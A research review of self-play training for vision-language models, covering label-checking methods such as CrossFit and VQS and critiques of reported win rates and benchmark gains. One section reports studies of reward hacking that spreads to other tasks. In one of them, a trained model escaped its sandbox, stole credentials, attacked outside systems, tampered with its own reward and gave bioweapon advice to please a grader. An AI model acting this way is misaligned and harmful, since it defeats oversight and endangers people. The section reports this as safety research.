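*False Frontiers* proposes CrossFit, which changes the solver that scores the generator's questions. It divides the source documents into two groups and trains an extra solver on the questions from each. Each extra solver scores new questions from the other group. The main solver still trains on all the questions.

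In the bridge example, the scoring solver has never trained on a question from that document, so it has not learned the wrong date from it. If it answers 1932 every time, none of its answers match the false label and the generator earns no reward.

The next table gives results after three rounds. Accuracy is the average over seven benchmarks with 1,325 questions in total. For comparison, Search-R1, which learns from external questions and answers, reached 40.1% and 43.4%.

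| Method | False agreement, 4B | False agreement, 9B | Accuracy, 4B | Accuracy, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 38.4% | 40.9% |
| Dr. Zero | 6.1% | 8.8% | 40.0% | 42.8% |
| Repeated verification | 5.7% | 7.2% | 40.7% | 43.6% |
| CrossFit | 3.0% | 3.7% | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| Both | 2.0% | 1.7% | 49.1% | 51.5% |

CrossFit scores 8.8 points higher than Dr. Zero with the smaller model and 8.4 points higher with the larger one. With this many questions, each score has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, so these differences are far larger than sampling error could explain, but the gains of 0.7 and 0.8 points from repeated verification could be chance. CrossFit helped most on questions that require combining several facts.

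The accuracy gain is surprisingly large for a change that affects only the generator's reward. Better labels may be part of the reason, since the share of correct pseudo-labels rose from 74.7% to 81.9% in the smaller model and from 73.7% to 85.1% in the larger one.

CrossFit also changes which questions the generator goes on to write, and easier questions might account for some of the fall in false agreement. Chen and colleagues therefore kept 3,000 questions and their labels fixed and changed only the training history of the scoring solver:

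| Scoring solver | False agreement, 4B | False agreement, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| The main solver | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| Separate solver, trained on the same sources | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Separate solver, with questions divided at random | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Separate solver, with sources divided | 0.4% | 0.1% |

A second solver must not have trained on the particular question or any other question from the same source, because two questions about one document can share the same mistake.

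False agreement was higher in the full CrossFit runs, at 3.0% and 3.7%, than in this test, possibly because a generator that keeps adapting finds other mistakes the solvers share. Both scoring solvers start from the same model, and different documents can repeat the same error. Chen and colleagues caution that false agreement can fall just because a system rejects difficult questions. CrossFit needed 72% to 79% more compute than Dr. Zero. Halving the extra solvers' training worked about as well on the fixed questions, but Chen and colleagues did not test this in a full run.

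An image version would put all questions about a picture and its near-duplicates in the same group. It might stop the loop from rewarding errors the solver learned from its labels, but not errors present from the start, such as those from the shared vision encoder.

Image systems may also start with more of these errors. In the first round, false agreement was below 0.5% in Dr. Zero, while an estimated 28% of VisPlay's pseudo-labels were wrong. If the solver's answers matched half of those wrong labels, false agreement would be 14% before any shared errors had built up.

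### Does reward hacking spread to other behavior?

A generator can learn to copy claims without any representation of how its reward works, because training makes the successful behavior more common. OpenAI uses "reward-seeking" for a broader behavior, in which a model represents its grader and adapts its behavior to what it predicts the grader will reward. Such a model might cheat on tasks it was not trained on.

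*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. The researchers trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew were open to reward hacking. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward, and gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorized attack.

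The spread was limited, and the model appeared to behave well where there was no clear grader or no harmful action that would earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or pursued reward beyond the current task. The problem is therefore hard to detect, because ordinary behavioral tests may not include the kind of grader that triggers it.

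Smaller experiments have found similar effects. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), small models that learned to reward hack also did so on kinds of tasks they had not trained on. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced the spread from reward hacking to wider misbehavior in an openly available training environment, with four or five runs per condition. Removing opportunities to cheat reduced the spread, as did inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the exploit is acceptable. Training on synthetic documents to instill a protective belief did not work, even though the model seemed to adopt the belief.

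It is less clear whether the problem is growing. In a September 2026 assessment of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment as severe as the incidents did. But *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

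None of these studies tested self-play with images, so it is unknown whether a VLM that learns to exploit a self-play game would also cheat elsewhere. The risk may depend on how a system divides the roles. DUEL trains the generator and the solver as separate models, so a solver used on its own would not directly inherit the generator's habit of writing invalid claims. RISE and PROVE use one set of weights for every role, so a habit learned while setting tasks could affect how the model answers them.

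## Which checks keep the training labels true?

The surest way to keep wrong labels out of training is to compute each answer, as Absolute Zero does by running Python. VQS (Verifiable QA Generation for Self-Evolving Models), by Heakl and colleagues, comes close to this for images by computing answers from a structured record of each image.

People wrote the question templates for VQS in advance, and training never changes them. VQS is not adversarial self-play, because it has no generator that gains when the solver fails. But it addresses the wrong labels that self-play produces, and an adversarial system could adopt some of its checks.

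### From image to record to answer

VQS starts with two copies of one VLM, a parser and a solver. The parser fills in a form that depends on the kind of image. For a photograph, the form lists up to ten objects, with their attributes, positions and relations. For a chart, it lists the values in each series; for a diagram, the labelled parts and arrows; and for an infographic, the entries with their numbers and units.

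A program then chooses a template, fills in the question from the record and computes the answer. The 70 template families range from looking up one value to testing whether a chart's two highest values add up to more than its three lowest. Finally, the parser rewrites the question in more natural language and leaves the answer unchanged. In a check of 437 rewritten questions, at least 99% still matched their programs at every model size.

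In the earlier mug example, the majority vote gave 2 for a photograph with one mug. The VQS program selects the objects called "mug" in the record, counts them and gets 1. If the two outvoted rollouts answered 1, each now receives an advantage of +1.22, and each rollout that answered 2 receives −0.82. These are the same advantages as under the majority label, with the signs reversed.

### Three filters

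A mistake in the record can still produce a wrong answer, so VQS runs a fact-check. It turns each field the program read into a short claim, and the parser's model checks each claim, answering yes or no. VQS drops the question if any answer is "no". For one chart, the record gave 4.8 for each of the last three years it covered, and the program computed 14.4 as the sum of the three highest values. On checking, the model read those years as 5.45, 5.4 and 5.45, so VQS dropped the question.

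This chart also shows a gap in the fact-check, which confirms what a record contains but doesn't detect what it leaves out. The form holds at most 24 values per series, so the record stopped at 2023, while the chart continued to 2030 and reached 5.9. Even if the parser had read all 24 values correctly, the sum would have been wrong, and the error would probably have passed the fact-check. The same error could occur if a record left out a second mug half hidden behind a book.

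The blind test removes questions that a model can answer without the image. The parser's model answers each question four times from the text alone, and VQS drops the question if at least three answers are right. The test drops a question about a stop sign's color if the sign is red but would keep it if the sign were green. This could create a new bias, since a solver trained mostly on questions with surprising answers might learn to avoid obvious answers. The test also discards some good questions by chance, because four random guesses at a yes-or-no question include at least three right ones 31% of the time.

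The difficulty filter has the solver answer each question eight times and removes the questions it always or never gets right. Unlike R-Zero and VisPlay, VQS measures difficulty against the computed answer, so a question counts as too hard, not too easy, if the solver keeps giving the same wrong answer.

The checker also helps train the parser. For each image, the parser writes four records, and the checker judges every claim in them. VQS keeps the best record as a training example if the share of its claims that pass is at least 0.10 above the average of the four. The record must also contain at least four claims, because very short records tend to score well. This produced 4,792 training examples from 12,000 images.

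### What human raters found

The 500 questions on which human raters found so many wrong labels covered the four kinds of image equally. Heakl and colleagues compared VQS with a majority vote over five answers and with a model judge that picked an acceptable answer from the same five. The last two columns convert their percentages into numbers of questions.

| Source of the answer | Questions kept | Correct among those kept | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
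|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQS | 76.0% | 94.4% | 359 | 21 |
| Majority vote | 92.0% | 76.4% | 351 | 109 |
| Model judge | 90.8% | 82.2% | 373 | 81 |

VQS produced about as many correct answers as majority voting, with a fifth as many wrong ones. Its stricter filtering can't easily explain the difference. To keep only 76% of the questions, as VQS did, majority voting would have to discard another 80, and even if all 80 had wrong answers, its accuracy would rise to only 92%. But the questions came from VQS's own templates, so the audit does not cover the freer questions that a generator such as VisPlay's can write.

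### Gains and ablations

The table shows average scores on ten benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3-VL. The last column gives the best gain among VisPlay, Vision-Zero, EvoLMM and two other methods that need no human labels.

| Model | Before training | VQS | Gain | Best other gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 59.22 | 62.40 | 3.18 | 1.01 |
| 4 billion parameters | 66.70 | 69.01 | 2.32 | 1.04 |
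| 8 billion parameters | 68.81 | 71.24 | 2.43 | 0.66 |

Two benchmarks, MMMU and ScienceQA, account for about half of the smallest model's total gain and two-thirds of the mid-sized model's. Both often require combining several facts from a chart, table or figure, which the longer templates train models to do. Three models from other families gained less, between 1.5 and 1.8 points.

The smallest model improved over three cycles on the same images, scoring 3.18, 3.41 and then 3.84 points above the original. At the start of each new cycle, the programs wrote new questions, and a formula gave the most weight to those the solver got right about half the time. A question solved in two of eight attempts had only 6% of the weight of one solved in four. The formula therefore does some of what an adaptive generator would do. Reselecting questions within a single run to suit the current solver brought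 no benefit.

Heakl and colleagues also removed one part of VQS at a time from the smallest model's training:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 59.2 |
| Full VQS | 62.4 |
| No difficulty filter | 62.1 |
| No blind test | 61.8 |
| No fact-check | 60.9 |
| Untrained parser | 58.0 |

With an untrained parser, the solver ended up worse than before training, even though 86.8% of the answers were correct. Spatial-Zero's test with model-made answers also produced no gain, with 86.7% correct. VisPlay, however, improved with much less accurate labels. One possible reason for the difference is that a wrong majority label is an answer the solver already tends to give, so it mostly reinforces an existing error. A wrong computed label may match only one rollout in eight. GRPO would give that rollout an advantage of +2.65, which could teach the solver a new error.

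The checker's selection of records explains only a small part of the parser's contribution. Training the parser on a randomly chosen record for each image raised the solver's score from 58.0 to 61.5, and choosing the record whose claims passed the checker most often added another 0.9.

### Can a model check its own reading?

VQS uses the same model as parser and checker, so if the model misreads the direction of an arrow once, it may repeat the mistake when asked to confirm its reading. CrossFit reduces this risk in text by scoring questions with a solver that never trained on their sources, but VQS has no such separation.

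To test the checker, Heakl and colleagues took 1,170 claims from the parser's records and added 247 false ones by changing a number or a label. The 2-billion-parameter checker rejected 244 of the 247, so it does not simply approve everything. But inserted errors are easier to catch than the parser's own errors, which come from misreading the image.

Four other VLMs then judged the same claims. At least two of them rejected 26.7% of the claims about arrows in diagrams that the VQS checker had accepted, and 8.3% of those about chart values, but none about whether an object was present. The other models can be wrong too, so these percentages are not the checker's error rates. The checker agreed most with the larger models and least with a small model from another family, which also accepted the most false claims. A useful second opinion therefore has to come from a model that is capable as well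 as different.

The paper's figures suggest that the checker misses more than half of the trained parser's false claims. People who rated a sample of the parser's records found 12.4% of the claims wrong, but the checker rejected only 5.6% of the parser's claims, though the two samples may not be comparable. The final answers are more accurate than this suggests, perhaps because each question uses only a few claims and some mistakes, such as a wrong color, don't affect the answer.

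A comparison with human annotations is more reassuring, because it shows that training made the parser more accurate and did not merely teach it to write claims that the checker accepts. The comparison uses F1, which combines the share of a record's facts that are right with the share of the annotated facts that it includes. Training raised the parser's F1 by 5.0 points on photographs, 6.6 on charts and 7.4 on diagrams, where it reached 82.6.

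### A supervisor for the questions

The quality supervisor in *RISE* checks the generator's questions and the majority answers to them. The generator earns a reward of 0.2 for a valid question, compared with up to 0.5 for difficulty and up to 0.2 for a rare type of question.

Validity has so little weight in the reward that an unanswerable question can score higher than a valid one. An unanswerable question that splits the solver's answers evenly scores 0.5, while a valid one on which eight of ten answers agree scores 0.4 (0.2 for difficulty and 0.2 for validity). The solver's main protection is therefore the supervisor's other task, filtering the training questions.

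The supervisor also checks that each question belongs to the type the generator assigned it. Without this check, the generator could label a counting question as "logical reasoning" and receive the bonus for a rare type.

*RISE* measured the supervisor's accuracy by comparing its decisions with those of a separate model, Qwen3.5-Plus. The supervisor caught about 90% of the faulty samples, but around 30% of the samples it rejected were fine. For example, if 40 of 100 samples were faulty, it would reject 36 of them along with about 15 good ones, leaving about 49 samples, 4 of them faulty. The supervisor's accuracy did not clearly decline during training. However, Qwen3.5-Plus comes from the same model family as the supervisor, so the two may make some of the same mistakes.

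The supervisor matters less for a model whose own questions are better. Without the supervisor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B collapsed, but Qwen3-VL-8B still improved from 53.4 to 56.2, compared with 57.4 for the full method. Late in training without it, about 30% of Qwen3-VL-8B's questions were still valid and correctly labeled, compared with less than 10% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Balancing the question types added 1.0 point for Qwen3-VL-8B, about as much as the supervisor did.

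### Changing the image in a known way

A check can also work without question-and-answer labels. In *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models*, Venkatraman, Thawkar and colleagues (2026) argue that rewards for agreement do not teach a model to look at the image. When they trained Qwen3-VL-2B with EvoLMM's method, its ScienceQA score rose by 3.6 points, but its score on OK-VQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, fell by 2.7.

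VISE has no separate generator. One VLM names a prominent object in a photograph and draws a box around it. A program then mirrors, crops or slightly rotates the picture, and the model draws the box again. The program can calculate where the first box should now be from the change it made to the picture.

Suppose the picture is 1,000 units wide and the first box runs from 100 to 300. The box should run from 700 to 900 in the mirrored picture. A model that draws exactly this box gets a reward of 1. If it draws the box from 100 to 300 again, the two boxes don't overlap, and half of the smallest rectangle around both is empty. The score is then −0.5, which VISE rescales to a reward of 0.25.

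VISE also blurs the area inside the first box and asks the model, before and after blurring, whether it can see the object. The model earns 1 if it answers yes and then no, and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the average of the two parts.

Neither part checks whether the model has identified the object correctly. A model that calls a wolf a dog can draw consistent boxes, report that the "dog" disappears when blurred, and earn the full reward. A box much larger than the object can also score well, because blurring the box still hides the object.

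Even so, the method reduced false descriptions. After 4,000 training steps on unlabeled photographs, the share of objects mentioned in Qwen3-VL-2B's captions that were not in the picture fell from 13.2% to 8.2%. The captions still mentioned 72% of the objects that were in the picture, so the model did not improve just by mentioning fewer objects. The blurring reward alone lowered the error to 9.1%, and the box reward alone lowered it to 11.9%. The effect was much smaller in the 8-billion-parameter model, where the error fell from 11.2% to 10.8%.

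Closer attention to images did not always improve reasoning. Heakl and colleagues tested VISE on LogicVista and MMStar, two benchmarks that the original paper had not used, and found lower scores at all three model sizes. At 4 billion parameters, scores fell by 2.1 points on LogicVista and 0.9 on MMStar.

### A few human examples

People can also provide a small set of examples to keep the questions from drifting. Yu and colleagues tested this with R-Few, a text-only version of R-Zero. They took either 1% (about 2,300 examples) or 5% (about 11,600) of WebInstruct, the dataset used to train General-Reasoner.

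The generator receives zero to five randomly chosen human examples before writing each question. The solver trains on both human and generated questions of medium difficulty, with extra weight on the human ones. The generated questions still get their labels from a majority vote, so the human examples influence which questions are generated but are not used to check the answers.

| Average of nine text benchmarks | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
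|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, full collection | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The larger R-Few model slightly outperformed General-Reasoner while using a twentieth as much human data. But Yu and colleagues did not compare R-Few with a model trained on the human examples alone, so some of R-Few's lead over R-Zero may come from training on correct answers.

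The examples did make the questions more stable. In R-Zero, a score for the variety of word pairs fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It later recovered, but only because the questions became much longer and so contained more distinct word pairs. R-Few's questions kept about the same length and variety throughout. Showing a VLM's generator a few human questions about images would have a similar effect, though this is an inference.

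### Proofs instead of judgments

In some kinds of programming, a checker can rule out all wrong answers. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), a generator writes specifications for small Rust programs, and a solver writes programs to meet them. The tool Verus accepts a program only if it can prove that the program meets its specification for every permitted input.

Ordinary tests are much weaker because they cover only a few inputs. If the task is to recognize prime numbers and the only test uses 3, a program that accepts only 3 will pass. Verus would reject that program, given a correct specification.

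Verus guarantees only that a program meets its specification, so an incomplete specification can let a wrong program pass. For example, a specification for finding the largest number in a list must require that the result is at least as large as every number in the list and that it appears in the list. If the generator omitted the second condition, Verus would accept a program that always returns the largest number the computer can store.

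Verus also rejects some correct programs because it can't prove everything that is true. GRPO would then make those correct programs less likely. Wilf and colleagues avoid this by fine-tuning the solver only on programs that Verus accepts. They leave the generator untrained but prompt it with a target difficulty and existing problems labeled with the solver's success rate.

The table gives the percentage of problems that a 3-billion-parameter model solved on its first attempt. In the first row, the model trained only on verified solutions to an existing set of 274 problems.

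| Training | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing problems only | 34.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| With generated problems | 65.6 | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| With generated problems, solutions not verified | 31.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 |

With verification, the generated problems roughly doubled the scores on two of the three tests, but without it they brought almost no benefit and lowered two of the scores. The experiment used no images, and VLMs have no equivalent of Verus for photographs. VQS can prove that an answer follows from its record, but not that the record matches the picture.

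### What the checks cost and what they miss

Each check replaces some of the human labeling with other work, and most of them limit what the model can practice:

| Method | Human work | Extra computation | What it can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heakl and colleagues | Forms for four kinds of image and 70 families of templates | Four records per image for parser training, then a verdict on each claim and 12 trial answers per question | Answers that a program can compute from the record |
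| *RISE* | Prompts and definitions of six question types | Verdicts on each question and its majority answer | Any question with a short answer, as far as the solver can judge it |
| Venkatraman and colleagues | Choice of image changes | A second box and two visibility answers per image | Whether the model locates an object consistently |
| Yu and colleagues, text | 2,300 to 11,600 examples | Longer prompts for the generator | Nothing directly, since the examples only guide the questions |
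| Wilf and colleagues, text | 274 starting problems | A proof attempt for each of ten programs per problem | Programs with a formal specification |

The VQS templates are the clearest example of human work limiting the range of questions. The smallest model gained 1.9 points with 10 template families and 3.18 with all 70. Heakl and colleagues also had a model write its own questions and programs, which would remove this limit, but only 85.3% of the questions matched what their programs computed, and the solver's average score fell by a point.

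Photo records can't be used to check some kinds of visual reasoning. A record with ten places can't support a count of the people in a crowd. Its short labels and simple relations also can't capture whether a face looks worried or relieved, or whether a crack in a wall looks dangerous. Questions about causes and intentions are even harder. If a photograph shows a cyclist stopped beside a car, a record of visible objects can't establish why the cyclist stopped. The supervisor in *RISE* could accept an answer to any of these questions, but it would rely on the same knowledge that produced the answer. Training on such questions still requires labels from people or from a model that is known to judge them well.

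## What do win rates and benchmark gains show?

True labels make good training possible, but they don't prove that the solver has improved. Papers on self-play rely on win rates from the game and benchmark scores as evidence of improvement.

### How a level win rate can hide change

A win rate compares two models that are both changing. In DARC's formula, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the solver's ability and the question's difficulty. The table shows three invented runs that start with the same pair of models. The last column gives the solver's accuracy on a fixed set of questions of difficulty 1.

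| | Solver's ability | Questions' difficulty | Win rate | Accuracy on fixed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of every run | 1.0 | 0.38 | 65% | 50% |
| Both models improve | 2.0 | 1.38 | 65% | 73% |
| Neither changes | 1.0 | 0.38 | 65% | 50% |
| Both get worse | 0.0 | −0.62 | 65% | 27% |

The win rate stays at 65% whether the solver learns a lot, learns nothing or forgets what it knew. A rising win rate is also ambiguous, because the solver may have improved or the questions may have become easier.

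VisPlay had the generator from each of three rounds write questions about the same 200 images, then tested every solver on all three sets.

| Questions from | Untrained solver | Round 1 solver | Round 2 solver | Round 3 solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 39.0 | 44.0 | 45.5 | 49.0 |
| Round 2 | 37.5 | 42.5 | 44.0 | 47.5 |
| Round 3 | 36.0 | 40.0 | 41.5 | 45.0 |

The solvers score almost the same on questions from their own rounds (44.0, 44.0 and 45.0), but accuracy on the first round's questions rises from 39.0 to 49.0. With one question per image, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but accuracy improves in every row.

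### DUEL's two win rates

Qiu and colleagues use "win rate" for two different quantities. In their plot of a training run, it means the solver's accuracy on the generator's claims, which starts at about 0.4 and settles near 0.65. They interpret the remaining error rate of about 0.35 as a sign that the generator keeps challenging the solver, though invalid claims could account for some of the errors.

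The starting value is surprisingly low. Half the claims are labeled "true", so random guessing would score 0.5, and a capable VLM should do better. Wrong labels, replies that the program couldn't parse, or noise in the first few steps could explain the low score. If the program couldn't parse many early replies, some of the rise to 0.65 may come only from the solver learning the reply format.

In the appendix tables, "win rate" means the share of the last 100 steps on which the solver earned more on true claims than on false ones. It ranges from 0.19 to 0.54 over 19 settings. This measures which way the solver leans, not how often it is right:

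| Solver | Accuracy | "Win rate" in the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 50% | 100% |
| Always answers "no" | 50% | 0% |
| Always right, and equally confident about both kinds of claim | 100% | About 50% |

A solver that has learned nothing therefore gets the highest possible value. Qiu and colleagues still treat higher values as better when they recommend a reward floor and compare reward formulas. A share measured over 100 steps has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so the difference between their values of 0.36 and 0.29 could easily be due to chance.

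DUEL's sensitivity tests show that the solver's win rate is a poor guide to ability. Increasing the weight of the similarity bonus raised the win rate, but increases beyond a moderate weight lowered benchmark accuracy.

### Testing against other opponents

Game researchers learn more from win rates by choosing opponents carefully. For example, they can save copies of both models during training and test each new solver against all the old generators. This can reveal the cycling that theory predicts. A solver might learn to catch altered colors, then forget how while learning to catch altered counts. Its win rate against the current generator could stay level, but its win rate against the generator that altered colors would fall. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar (2019) was both trained and tested against saved opponents.

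VisPlay's table of questions and solvers is a small test of this kind. Wang and colleagues ran a simpler one for Vision-Zero, playing the trained model against the untrained one. Training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's win rate from 50% to 71%, measured over 100 games, half as a civilian and half as the spy. The standard error is about 4.5 points, so the model clearly became better at the game, but it was tested against a single, weak opponent.

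A stricter test is to use an unseen opponent, such as a generator from a separate training run or another model family. Two models that train together may develop habits that work only between them. For example, a solver that relies on clues in its partner's wording could do badly against a generator that writes differently. None of the papers on DUEL, VisPlay, EvoLMM, Vision-Zero or VQS reports a test against an unseen opponent.

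The most demanding test is to freeze the solver and train a new generator only to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) did this with KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could beat the new program. KataGo's results against ordinary opponents had not revealed this weakness.

The same search would be harder to run on DUEL, which has no equivalent of Go's rules against illegal moves to exclude invalid claims. A new generator would probably win by attaching wrong labels. To learn anything about the solver's visual perception, researchers would have to count only claims that a person or a program had confirmed. Failing to find a weakness also wouldn't prove that there is none.

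### What other teams found

Beating a strong opponent shows only that a model is good at the game. Benchmarks test whether the skill carries over to other tasks, and the gains reported in the original papers vary widely. VisPlay (He et al.) reports gains of 16.7 points for its smallest model and 8.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Vision-Zero (Wang et al.) reports a gain of about 3 points on reasoning. The scores in EvoLMM (Thawakar et al.) for Qwen2.5-VL-7B imply an average gain of 1.3 points over eight benchmarks.

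Heakl and colleagues ran all three methods on Qwen3-VL and tested the results on ten benchmarks. The gains were much smaller:

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisPlay | +0.26 | −0.23 | +0.21 |
| EvoLMM | +0.32 | +0.19 | +0.28 |
| Vision-Zero | +0.78 | +0.49 | +0.65 |

This comparison warrants caution because Heakl and colleagues were promoting a rival method, VQS, and had less incentive to tune the others. Their base models were also newer than those in the original papers and may have had less room to improve. Most of the benchmarks also differed from those in the original papers.

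Both groups applied EvoLMM to Qwen3-VL-2B. Thawakar and colleagues reported gains of 2.6 points on MMMU and 2.5 on ScienceQA, while Heakl and colleagues found gains of 0.2 and 3.6 in their rerun. Since the rerun did better on ScienceQA, it doesn't look like a deliberately weak version of EvoLMM. Its average gain was only 0.3 points, largely because it lost 2.7 points on OK-VQA, a benchmark the original paper didn't include. Without OK-VQA, the average gain would be 0.7 points.

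A rival is also unlikely to have invented the loss on OK-VQA, because Venkatraman and colleagues, a team that includes most of EvoLMM's authors, reported the same loss in their paper on VISE. Salman Khan is an author of all three papers, which makes an unfair test of EvoLMM less likely but also means that the two reports of the loss may not be independent.

EvoLMM may be sensitive to its settings. Thawakar and colleagues list a batch size of 1 and a constant learning rate of 0.000001 in the main paper, but a batch size of 128 and a decaying rate of 0.00001 in the supplement. The gain also depends on which weights training can change. The average rose by 1.3 points when training changed only small added LoRA weights, but fell by 0.1 points when it could change all the weights.

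Three teams have published scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with Vision-Zero on the computer-drawn scenes, so differences between base models don't affect the comparison.

| Gain from Vision-Zero | Wang and colleagues | Thawakar and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| MathVerse | 4.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| MMMU | 4.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Differences in test software may explain part of the gap. On MathVerse, the untrained model scored 49.0 with VLMEvalKit, which Wang and colleagues used, and 43.8 with lmms-eval, which the other two teams used. But on MathVista, all three teams' starting scores were within 0.3 points of each other, and they still found gains of 4.0, 0.0 and 2.2.

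Every team that tested a rival's method found its own better, so none of these rankings is reliable. Still, Vision-Zero's average gain was positive but below 1 point in every outside test. That is a better estimate of what a new user could expect than the 3 points reported in the original paper.

### How certain is DUEL's gain?

DUEL's average gain of 1.4 points is much larger than the spread that Qiu and colleagues report. If the errors on the eight benchmarks are independent, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.1 points. But the reported spread probably doesn't include variation between training runs.

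The paper's other tables suggest that these differences are considerable. Two of its experiments trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 1,000 mixed images, apparently with the same method:

| Benchmark | Data-scaling experiment | Domain experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI2D | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| MMMU | 51.9 | 50.9 |
| MuirBench | 59.4 | 58.4 |
| ScienceQA | 89.3 | 89.2 |
| VisNumBench | 42.9 | 42.8 |

The two runs differ by a point or more on three of the five benchmarks. The untrained model's scores also vary. On MMMU it scores 51.2 in the main table and 50.2 in the domain experiment, a larger difference than DUEL's 0.7-point gain on that benchmark. The average gain over the five benchmarks is 1.5 points in one experiment and 0.9 in the other, each measured against that experiment's own baseline.

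DUEL probably helps, since scores rose for all four base models, but the evidence is too weak to rank it above methods that score half a point lower.

### When training and test images come from the same place

DUEL and EvoLMM train on about 1,000 images from each of six collections, including ChartQA and AI2D, which both papers also use as tests. EvoLMM also trains and tests on InfographicVQA. Neither method uses the human-written questions about these images, so the test answers don't leak directly. But a solver that has practiced reading a chart by judging dozens of claims about it would have an advantage if the same chart appeared in the test.

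Benchmarks usually divide their images into a training part and a test part to prevent this. Wang and colleagues state that their charts come from ChartQA's training part. Thawakar and colleagues mention training images for one side experiment on ChartQA and say they test on the official evaluation parts. They don't say which part supplied the 6,000 images for their main runs. Qiu and colleagues copied that setup and don't name the part either. He and colleagues took VisPlay's images from a large mixed collection, and Heakl and colleagues reused the images from VISE. None of the five papers reports searching for duplicates between training and test images.

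Shared images seem to explain at most a small part of the gains. DUEL's average gain is 1.9 points on ChartQA and AI2D and 1.2 on the other six benchmarks. EvoLMM's average gain is 1.4 points on the three shared collections and 1.2 on the other five.

DUEL's domain experiment supports the same conclusion. A version trained only on geometry images still gained 1.8 points on AI2D, a benchmark of science diagrams, compared with 1.7 for the version trained on mixed images. Including AI2D's own images in training therefore brought no visible advantage. The experiment did not include ChartQA, where DUEL's gain is largest. EvoLMM also improved on benchmarks that supplied none of its training images, including a 1.3-point gain on DocVQA, which asks about documents.

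### Would any reward have helped?

A score can rise after reinforcement learning even if the reward contains no useful information. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a text-only model, with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by about 21 points. Rewarding a wrong answer to each problem raised the score by about 24 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by about 29. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from the random rewards.

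One explanation for the gains is that training strengthened useful behaviors Qwen already had, such as working through a problem in code. Another, from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), is that Qwen2.5's training data included many of the test problems. Given the first part of a MATH-500 problem, the model could often complete the rest word for word. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards improved its performance.

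These experiments used text, but VLMs might improve in the same way. This possibility matters because DUEL, VisPlay, EvoLMM and Vision-Zero all present their main results on Qwen2.5-VL. None of the four papers reports a control for it, which would keep the whole loop but assign the solver's rewards at random.

In EvoLMM, Thawakar and colleagues trained the model with a graded reward and, separately, with an all-or-nothing reward for matching the majority answer. The graded reward raised the model's average over eight benchmarks by 1.3 points, while the all-or-nothing reward lowered it by 0.4. In VQS, the solver ended below its starting score when about 13% of the computed answers were wrong. Both results suggest that whether training improves a VLM depends on the reward. DUEL, EvoLMM and Vision-Zero also improved models outside the Qwen family, so a quirk of Qwen can't explain all their gains.

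### Questions that don't need the picture

A model can score higher on a benchmark without using the image better, because some questions contain enough clues in the text. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) tested models without the images. Google's Gemini Pro still answered 42.9% of MMMU's questions correctly, well above chance. The paper introduced MMStar, a benchmark limited to questions that require the image.

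In tests by Heakl and colleagues, VisPlay, EvoLMM and Vision-Zero raised the MMMU score at all three model sizes, by 1.1 points on average. They lowered the MMStar score at all three sizes, by 0.3 points on average. One would expect this if the models had become better at reasoning from text but not at seeing.

The pattern is only suggestive. The nine results share three baseline scores, so one baseline that was high by chance would make three of the results look worse. Scores also fell in all nine cases on SEED-Bench, which covers visual understanding more broadly, so the losses may have another cause.

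Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' own results, Vision-Zero's score rose from 54.3 to 58.8 on MMMU but only from 37.0 to 37.7 on MMMU-Pro. MMMU-Pro leaves out questions that text-only models could answer, but it also offers more answer options and places some questions inside the image, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that the model had relied on text.

MathVerse could help to show whether the gains come from better visual perception, because it presents each problem in several versions, with some of the information moved from the text into the diagram. Better perception should help most where the diagram carries the most information. The papers on DUEL, VisPlay, EvoLMM and Vision-Zero all use MathVerse, but their main results give only one overall score.

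### When a model marks the answers

VisPlay's unusually large gains may depend on its use of a language model to judge whether each answer was correct. VisPlay says this makes the evaluation more robust, but one of the two papers it cites in support is about the failures of such judges.

Some scores before training are too low to measure fairly what the models knew. He and colleagues describe MMMU as a benchmark of four-option questions, so random guessing would score 25%. Both Qwen models scored below that before training, probably because many replies were cut short or were in a form the judge did not accept. If so, training could raise the score considerably just by teaching the model to finish with a clear answer.

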